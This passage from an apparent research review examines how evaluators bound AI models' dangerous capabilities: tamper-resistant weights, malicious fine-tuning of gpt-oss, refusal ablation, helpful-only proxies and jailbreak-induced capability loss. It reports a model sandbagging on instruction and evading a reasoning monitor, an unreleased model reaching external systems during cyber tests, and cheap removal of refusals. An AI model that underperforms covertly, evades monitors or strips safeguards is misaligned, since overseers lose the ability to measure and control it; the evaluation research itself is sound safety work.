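Evaluators can avoid the problem by fine-tuning the developer's existing version without the component. Because the component adds no ability, removing it does not inflate the result as restoring a virology module would. A rule about permitted weights should therefore exclude parts that give the attacker extra ability and let evaluators remove parts that only obstruct training.

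Huang and colleagues assume a different attacker, who has a single GPU and about 100 harmful examples and updates only the exposed weights. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component, arguing that these require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This argument depends on encryption or some other hardening, and the team does not claim to have a finished product. An attacker who gets past the hardening can train the model like any other open-weight model.

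Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar goal in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They push the inputs of selected neurons so far below zero that almost no gradient passes through them. To show why this might be needed, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on facts about invented authors, leaving out 20 authors, and applied several unlearning methods to make it resist learning about those 20. After RMU, the model scored 0.032 on a measure of how easily someone can extract the facts. Fine-tuning on some of the facts raised the score to 0.257.

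The team computed both scores on the facts used for the fine-tuning, which were new to the model. The rise therefore came entirely from new learning and is no evidence of what a prompt could have elicited before the fine-tuning.

### Abilities behind a key

Evaluators can separate the two cases by training on some invented facts and testing on others. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, used this approach on a model with an ability hidden in its published weights. The model works as an ordinary language model as published, but someone with a secret key can unlock the hidden ability by rearranging the weights. The key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons to swap, covering about 5% of the parameters.

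El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with 180 million parameters to memorise 400 invented biographies in its keyed order. They then simulated an attacker with half the biographies but no key by fine-tuning all the weights in the published order. The model learned the 200 biographies it was fine-tuned on. After 100 passes, it still did not recall any of the other 200, nor did two control models that had never been trained on them. One invented person's age and salary don't help predict another's, so any success on the second half would have been a clear sign of elicitation. A test with virology papers would be less clean, because learning one paper makes the next easier to predict.

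Putting the weights in the keyed order recovers everything, so F is 100% recall, while M is zero. Zero may be about right for someone who can only send prompts, since a prompt cannot rearrange weights. For someone who has downloaded the model, it is right only while the key stays secret. Applying 85% of the correct swaps recovers almost nothing, so trial and error gives an attacker little sign of progress. But the key to this model takes up less than 6 kilobytes, and anyone who obtains a copy gets the whole ability without training. The team offers no cryptographic proof of security and did not test attackers who search for the swaps with substantial computing power.

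### Experts cut out before release

A developer can avoid the risk of a leaked key by deleting the dangerous part of the model before release. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with mixture-of-experts models that are already pretrained. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and then deletes them. It then applies a light round of RMU unlearning to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

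On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the removal survives ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions that excluded life-science material. The REX model ended at 42.8%, while a model that had only undergone RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

These figures don't set an upper bound for an attacker, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the hazardous experts attached and removed them afterwards. The router could send related text to those experts, so removing them also removed many of the unwanted updates. A developer could reasonably finish training a model this way before release. But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, and any training would change the weights that remain, so a test for that threat has to start from the version without them.

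Such a test could well give a higher score, because the experts did not contain all the hazardous knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU cleanup lowered it further to 29.6%. The ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 55.0%. More than two thirds of the original drop came from RMU, an unlearning method, and a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning can often reverse unlearning.

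### Access that a server controls

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can leave the private modules in place and decide for each request whether to use them. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) base the decision on the user's credentials, which nothing in the prompt can alter. They tried to bypass this control with false claims of authority, malformed credentials and requests from different users in the same batch. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have refused access.

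They also put a similar control on a LoRA adapter. Their instruments recorded 1,225 calls to parts of the adapter during requests that should not have used it. This was a tiny fraction of the adapter's normal use, but an evaluator still cannot rely on a module's setting to confirm that it is off. The permitted weights should match the ones that actually run.

Huang and Singh assume that the attacker cannot change the weights, and they don't claim that the public part of the model lacks the private ability. Their test shows which parts of the model a prompt can use. To get an upper bound on what a prompt can elicit from those parts, they would have to fine-tune the public part.

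A provider serving a GRAM model would rely on the same kind of control. If that control fails, or if someone steals the complete model, the attacker can switch on the virology module and get a compute ratio of about 0.98 without any fine-tuning. A developer can prevent this by deleting the module before publishing the weights, but an attacker can still add a new module and train it on virology papers for as long as money and data allow.

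## gpt-oss: fine-tuning an open-weight model for the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to decide how much money and data to assume an attacker would have. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about how a model would behave after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested it. They used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models.

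Users of gpt-oss can change any of its weights, so this test allows changes to all of them. An attacker with the same resources could match the measured score, so the score is at best an estimated ceiling, and only for attackers with less skill or money than the testing team.

### The assumed attacker and the training

The attacker in this test understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, and they note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data.

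The team calls the approach malicious fine-tuning and divides it into two kinds. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It cut refusals to nearly 0% and preserved general ability. Domain training is also meant to make the model better at biology or cybersecurity. For biology, the team trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser, with extra training on finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it trailed experts most. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden text to find. They kept the challenges from professional contests for the final test.

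### Biology: large gains, partly from lost refusals

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which they used as a proxy for what jailbreaks could get out of o3. They also tested three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

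| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80%, the experts' most common answers | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in protocols) | 54%, an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
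| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests during training. The clearest case is Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scores zero because it refuses every question, but the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. On the two protocol tests, it fell short of the experts, even though the team had built training data for that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with the team on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

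A good jailbreak would probably have achieved some of the gain on Gryphon Free Response. The rival open models also refused these questions, and the team used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them. The team reports no such attack on gpt-oss, so the results don't show how much better the fine-tuned model did than gpt-oss would have done with the best available prompt.

### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

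Training raised the score on professional capture-the-flag challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on these unless the team gave them hints.

Wallace and colleagues then tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and having the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method gained more than four percentage points, and neither would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

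An attacker can also simply try again. The team modelled the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. A lower α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. With made-up values of p = 0.1 and α = 1, 14 attempts would be enough to solve 75% of the challenges, but with α = 0.5 it would take about 170. The curve fitted to gpt-oss implies 367 attempts for 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses could afford that many, while someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

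### When training adds to prompting

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, since the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks and browsing was rarely useful. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model was bad at working independently. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills before the experiment.

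Fine-tuning therefore adds most when a model is withholding an ability or hasn't learned to use a helpful tool. If the model already attempts every task and its developer has trained it hard on similar work, the fine-tuned score may be only slightly above the prompted one. A better prompt could then exceed the fine-tuned score, as the best prompt did on the original Llama model in Che's experiments.

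A flat result can also mean that the training was inadequate. The failure of several different methods makes this less likely for the capture-the-flag challenges, although the methods shared much of their data and used similar tools. The cyber ranges provide less evidence, because when every model scores zero, training could have improved the model a good deal without raising its score.

### Why the true maximum may be higher

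Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. First, their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The cyber data covered cryptography well but contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Second, they used basic tools, whereas other researchers have had better results with systems that divide an attack among several agents. Third, reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses the knowledge it already has. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so an attacker might gain more by training the model on documents about it.

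METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, found further gaps and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight. OpenAI ran two of the six additional tests METR proposed. It had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It also excluded attackers with more resources than the one it had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the new weights, which others could then build on.

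METR also asked what score would count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how far the fine-tuned model was from "High". They know only that it mostly scored below o3, which METR describes as close to the threshold. The o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA.

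### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI considered the release acceptable for two reasons. The fine-tuned model stayed below "High", a threshold for absolute risk (how much harm a model could help someone do). It also posed little marginal risk, because it added little to what people could already do with other open models. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because a developer has few ways to intervene after publishing a model's weights.

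The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with. The rivals would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the measured difference is likely to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, which makes it a cautious estimate of marginal risk. The comparison doesn't measure absolute risk, because an attacker can do the same harm with gpt-oss whether or not a rival model is as good.

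Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small marginal risks can add up over many releases. If each of 15 successive releases raises the highest worst-case score among open models by 2 points on a 100-point test, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the record rises by 30 points in total. A developer who considers only marginal risk would never find a reason to stop. The team therefore advises developers to consider absolute risk as well, and expects that even small open models could reach "High" if progress continues.

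### Measuring what safeguards hide

OpenAI's test required a large budget and in-house training methods. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a much cheaper one that covers only the removal of refusals. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy comes from WMDP and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the rise in E when evaluators remove the safeguards. The toolkit does this either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to cancel an internal signal associated with refusing.

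The FAR.AI team tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. E therefore stayed below 0.05 for all but one of the original models but grew with size for the models without safeguards.

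The gap widens largely because the increase in compliance is multiplied by the model's knowledge. Suppose removing safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every size. The gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The safeguards would be equally fragile in both, but the larger model would have more knowledge to reveal once they were removed. An evaluator who tested only the original models would see almost no difference between the two.

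E is a rough proxy. A model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would still score about 0.25. The accuracy figure also comes from harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that E would overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous ones. When evaluators removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, answers to harmless trivia questions typically became 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while refusal ablation left their quality about the same. An evaluator who only fine-tuned might therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from the model.

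### Following a model through training

Before-and-after scores also miss what happens during the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune each model for 500 steps on several kinds of biology data and test it every 100 steps. At step t they calculate

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio and capability is the average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under this curve over the whole run. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages per step. A model that holds out for 400 steps before giving way scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state.

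The small Phi-3-Mini ranked first among 11 models, with a score of 0.358. The best of three Llama models with built-in defences scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 model of the same size. That 0.005 lead means little, because changing the batch size, a routine training setting, moved the ordinary model's score by 0.022.

The Llama model with the TAR defence came last. Its average safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the dangerous biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to produce usable answers at all. Its average capability score was 0.144. Multiplying the two scores prevents a model from ranking highly just because it is too broken to answer dangerous questions.

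TRI compares how well models hold up and does not estimate a worst case. An upper bound depends on the highest dangerous score at any point in the run, which an average does not show. That peak may come before the last step, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models' scores sometimes recovered temporarily during training. An attack of five hundred steps is also modest. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers of defences often claimed resistance to thousands of steps, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred.

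### Worst-case tests in 2026

In 2026, no developer of a leading open-weight model seems to have published a test like OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case evaluations with adversarial fine-tuning for open-weight systems, because testing inputs and outputs can't show what a modified model would do. But the main government evaluations of open models in 2026 relied on prompting.

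One of them is the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI left the model's safeguards in place and describes its findings on refusals as a "lower bound", since users can remove the safeguards. Z.ai had published no results on cyber ability or safeguards.

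The gpt-oss results suggest that this omission matters most in biology. GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, so anti-refusal training would have had no refusals to remove there. But the model did refuse some sensitive biology questions, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so fine-tuning could reveal much more than those prompts did.

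Independent researchers have removed the refusals of at least one large open model, Kimi K2.5. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues did this for under $500, and the model kept nearly all of its abilities. That is less than a two-thousandth of the budget OpenAI assumed. Another secondary account, *Automated draft from LLL*, reports that the work took about ten hours and cut refusals from 100% to 5%. But removing refusals is the cheap kind of malicious fine-tuning, and neither account mentions an attempt to make the model better at biology or hacking.

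*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies malicious fine-tuning to a different type of model, one trained on biological sequences. It examines how little fine-tuning an attacker needs and whether the gains carry over to unseen sequences. Testing on unseen sequences helps to distinguish general ability from memorisation.

The model OpenAI used for comparison, o3, is now outdated. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3, and close in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published about two weeks after the GLM-5.2 assessment, reports a further advance. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert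 about 20 hours. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models.

The network had no active defenders and differs from the ranges on which gpt-oss scored zero. But an open-weight model can now carry out a complete attack of this kind without any reported fine-tuning. TechInformed reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, has since published the model's weights. A developer repeating OpenAI's argument for a new model could no longer treat o3 as safely below the frontier. Kimi K3 is also harder to test in this way because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so the same seven-figure budget would pay for much less training.

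## Closed frontier models: versions that do not refuse as a stand-in for jailbreaks

Users of a closed model usually cannot retrain it as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, so its refusals are their main obstacle. A developer can ask the dangerous questions of a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, and treat its score as a ceiling on what users could get from the public version by bypassing its refusals. Wallace and colleagues describe the helpful-only o3 in their comparison as an "upper-bound proxy" for both jailbreaking o3 and splitting a harmful task into harmless questions that o3 will answer.

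### Jailbreaks and split tasks

A helpful-only version of a model can stand in for a jailbroken one if a jailbreak only makes the model comply. The helpful-only version would then give the same answer without a jailbreak, so it should score at least as high. But a prompt can also improve the answers of a model that already complies fully, as one did in Che's experiments, so evaluators should also try their best prompts on the helpful-only version.

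Splitting a task into steps gets around refusals without a jailbreak. The helpful-only version should answer the same series of questions about as well as the public version does, so the proxy holds if evaluators test it that way. It may not hold if they ask for the whole task at once. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would get all ten right in a single answer only about 35% of the time. Someone who asks about one step at a time, recognises a wrong answer and asks again would succeed more often, so 35% would be too low as a ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools in its list of cyber threats.

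Wallace and colleagues also used the helpful-only version of o3 as a stand-in for a jailbroken o3 when they estimated how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do. If a jailbroken o3 was weaker in practice than the helpful-only version, people could do less than they assumed, and gpt-oss added more. Overestimating a jailbroken o3 is cautious when assessing the risk from o3 itself, but it understates the risk that another model adds. This problem does not affect their other question, whether gpt-oss was close to the "High" level in biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so the full ability of o3 was the right comparison.

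### Removing refusals and training a skill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's general rules for such tests. It covers models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tests should approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, training one if necessary. They also adapt the test to the attacker's access, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

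For a closed model, the framework calls for removing refusals but not for training that maximises a dangerous skill. Wallace and colleagues did both with gpt-oss. To compare its biology scores with those of the closed model o4-mini, they gave o4-mini only the anti-refusal training.

Leaving out skill training fits the threat from customers, who cannot do such training unless the developer sells a fine-tuning service. OpenAI lists the start of such a service among the changes that may call for a new assessment. But evaluators also fine-tune models to estimate what undiscovered prompts could do, and a helpful-only version is a weaker guide to that because it only covers prompts that overcome a refusal. A prompt or scaffold that makes the model better at the task could still raise the score, as the passwords did on locked models that attempted every question. Training on the task would cover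 more of these cases, but it might teach the model something new.

OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what users might achieve, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It can still consistently call helpful-only o3 an upper-bound proxy for attackers who have today's tools and only need to get past refusals. The lower bound allows for attackers who may have better tools next year. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of attacker it is about.

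In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model had reached external systems during cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Counting refusals as correct answers

Evaluators can also estimate a ceiling by giving the model full marks for every question it refuses, which doesn't require training a separate version. OpenAI did this with Astra on four tests for the "High" level in biology and calls the result a "conservative upper bound". The threshold in each test comes from the scores of human experts.

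| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's score there is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. The adjusted score is equivalent to 54, because it counts 16 refusals or cautious partial answers as successes. On ProtocolQA, Astra stays below the threshold even when every refusal is counted as a success, which is strong evidence that refusals do not explain the low score.

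SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of the calculation instead. On the tacit-knowledge test, this would give about 38 out of 44, or 86%. That is reasonable if the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, but 86% is too high if they are harder and too low if they are easier. OpenAI avoids this guess by assuming the best possible performance on the refused questions.

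Marking every refusal as correct gives a true upper bound for an attacker who obtains answers to the refused questions and changes nothing else. A better prompt might also correct some of the six wrong answers that Astra gave. The method also makes a more cautious model look more capable, and a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training. Comparing such scores across models could therefore mislead readers about how fast dangerous abilities are growing.

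### Helpful-only scores below the Critical level

OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra to decide whether the model had reached the "Critical" level in biology. A model reaches this level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI introduced three tests based on unpublished laboratory data, in which the model has to predict experimental results.

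| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which mammalian receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did worse than the public model on the protein test but slightly better on the other two. The lower protein score may be due to chance, or the extra training may have made the model less capable, as Taylor and colleagues saw when they trained refusals out of their models. OpenAI reports the higher score.

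Such small differences suggest that refusals had little effect on these results, as in the cyber tests of gpt-oss. Better tools, better prompts or training on similar problems could still raise the scores. OpenAI tried various scaffolds and prompts, and it acknowledges that more scaffolding, prompting or fine-tuning could bring out further ability. A helpful-only score adds little assurance here beyond the public model's score.

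The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI describes them as preliminary and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra is well below all three, so moderate changes to the thresholds would not affect the decision. On a fourth test, which concerns a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scores 0.528, closer to the threshold of 0.600.

Evaluators need an upper bound on a model's abilities only when they want to conclude that it has not crossed a threshold. To rate Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed only examples of what the model could do. In one trial, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. A better attack could only strengthen that finding. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra had not crossed the threshold, which could be wrong if the testers failed to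 bring out an ability.

Deliberate underperformance would create the same problem. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

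These experiments measured what Astra can do when instructed, not how likely it is to do so by itself. But neither of OpenAI's adjustments would correct for an answer that looks like an honest mistake, because it is not a refusal. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for a method that overcomes sandbagging, or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. One such method is training on the task, which Taylor and colleagues recommend for this reason.

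### The ability that a jailbreak costs

A helpful-only score could also be too high, because a jailbreak may make a model comply but leave it less able to help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence for this. The researchers tried to reproduce a published attack that reportedly worked on 43% of requests to GPT-4, and found that most of the answers were empty or incoherent. Many researchers were counting any answer other than a refusal as a success. One common method, which searches replies for refusal phrases, scored them on average 0.48 higher than human judges did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

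The StrongREJECT grader, which Che and colleagues later used, also takes the quality of the answer into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer scores close to zero even though the model complied.

To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where the model had no reason to refuse. They put 313 harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained without the usual refusals, and 171 harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that were best at making other models comply tended to lower scores in both settings. If this held for every attack, a helpful-only model's score would be a safe upper bound on the score of a jailbroken model.

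It did not hold for every attack, even in 2024. An attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have had an average score between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models with safety training. The requests were also fairly easy, since Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A jailbreak that leaves a model able to answer such questions may still ruin its answers to harder ones. Souly and colleagues counted a method called PAIR among the effective attacks, but Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that it could reduce a model's performance on mathematics and biology questions by more than 90%.

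### Smaller losses in stronger models

Two years later, the loss had become much smaller in the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme or from expert red-teamers, many of whom had been attacking deployed safeguards. The team, which works at Anthropic, used harmless multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences, so that refusals would not affect the scores. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best. They define the loss as

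1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak) / (accuracy without it).

Averaged over all the jailbreaks and five benchmarks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. The table gives the accuracy of both models, starting with the benchmarks that need the least reasoning.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
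|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from CloningScenarios, a set of long problems about assembling DNA, where its accuracy fell by nearly a quarter. Without that benchmark, the average loss would be about 3.5%.

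Stronger models lose less accuracy partly because many jailbreaks give the model extra work before it can answer the question. In a check of transcripts from three models, success at this extra work correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could do some of these tasks that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that add more text to the prompt also tend to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69).

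Jailbreaks also reduce accuracy more on questions that require reasoning. To measure how much reasoning each benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy under the best prompting method. The gap was 1 percentage point on WMDP-Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When jailbroken, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The team considers this pattern only suggestive, because it rests on just five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. For example, the problems in CloningScenarios are so long that a typical jailbreak adds nearly 16,000 tokens to them, so length may explain part of the large loss there.

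Many existing tests of dangerous knowledge resemble WMDP-Bio in form, so a jailbroken frontier model will probably score about as high on them as one that never refuses. Planning an attack or diagnosing a failed experiment takes more reasoning, so on those tasks the score of a model that never refuses may be further above the best a jailbreak can achieve.

The loss also protects developers for less time than readers might expect from the percentages. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. If jailbreaks set a model back by roughly one generation, a developer who relied on the loss for safety would be protected only until the next release.

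### The best attack, not the average one

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the best attack that works is a better guide to the accuracy a successful attacker would lose than the average of all 28. Zhu and colleagues consider Boundary Point Jailbreaking the strongest. It is an automated attack, apparently the one that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy at maximum effort. The attack got past the filters on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. The next best attack reached 84% on two of the three protected models, which lost 10% to 14% of their accuracy.

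Zhu and colleagues compared 135 variants of the attack on Sonnet 4.5 and found no trade-off between evading the filters and keeping the answers accurate, though defenders might hope for one. The correlation between how suspicious the filter rated a variant and how much the variant reduced accuracy was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Because the loss is so small, the ceiling has almost no margin, and an attacker who also writes good prompts could exceed it. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored 59.1% when the prompt demanded an immediate answer and 92.4% with the best of the ten ways of asking. With a jailbreak and the best way of asking, it averaged 87.3%. An evaluator who tested a helpful-only version with only the immediate-answer prompt would have set the ceiling 28 points below what jailbroken models achieved. Few evaluators would use such a poor prompt, but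 the example shows that the wording of a question can matter far more than the jailbreak. Evaluators need to put as much effort into prompts and tools for the helpful-only version as a determined attacker would.

The gap between helpful-only and jailbroken scores may be wider on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the team gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 thirty biology tasks that required it to search the web and direct other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40% on average, to about 35%. This version had no refusals to overcome, so the whole difference is lost ability. Used as a stand-in for jailbreaks, the helpful-only score would have been 23 points above the average score under attack.

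However, the individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and the least damaging jailbreak left the score at about 57.6%, one point below the ceiling. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much more damage here than on single questions. Zhu and colleagues think this was because the attack interfered with the task instructions, a fault that an attacker could probably fix. They had also adapted the jailbreaks to these tasks in only one way, and the model followed the jailbreak's instructions only part of the time. The 40% loss may therefore reflect a first attempt at such attacks more than what is possible.

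Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They would accept a lower risk estimate on these grounds only if someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence comes from one family of models and from harmless questions, and they assume that the losses would be similar for harmful ones. Even so, they are right that developers should have to demonstrate the loss, since a single jailbreak that leaves the model's ability intact would make the lower estimate unsafe.

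### Severity and likelihood

A helpful-only score estimates how much the model could help someone who has got past every safeguard. It is evidence of how severe misuse could be, but not of how likely anyone is to get past the safeguards. Two models could have the same helpful-only score even if finding a universal jailbreak costs over 200 times as much for one as for the other, as it did in FAR.AI's comparison.

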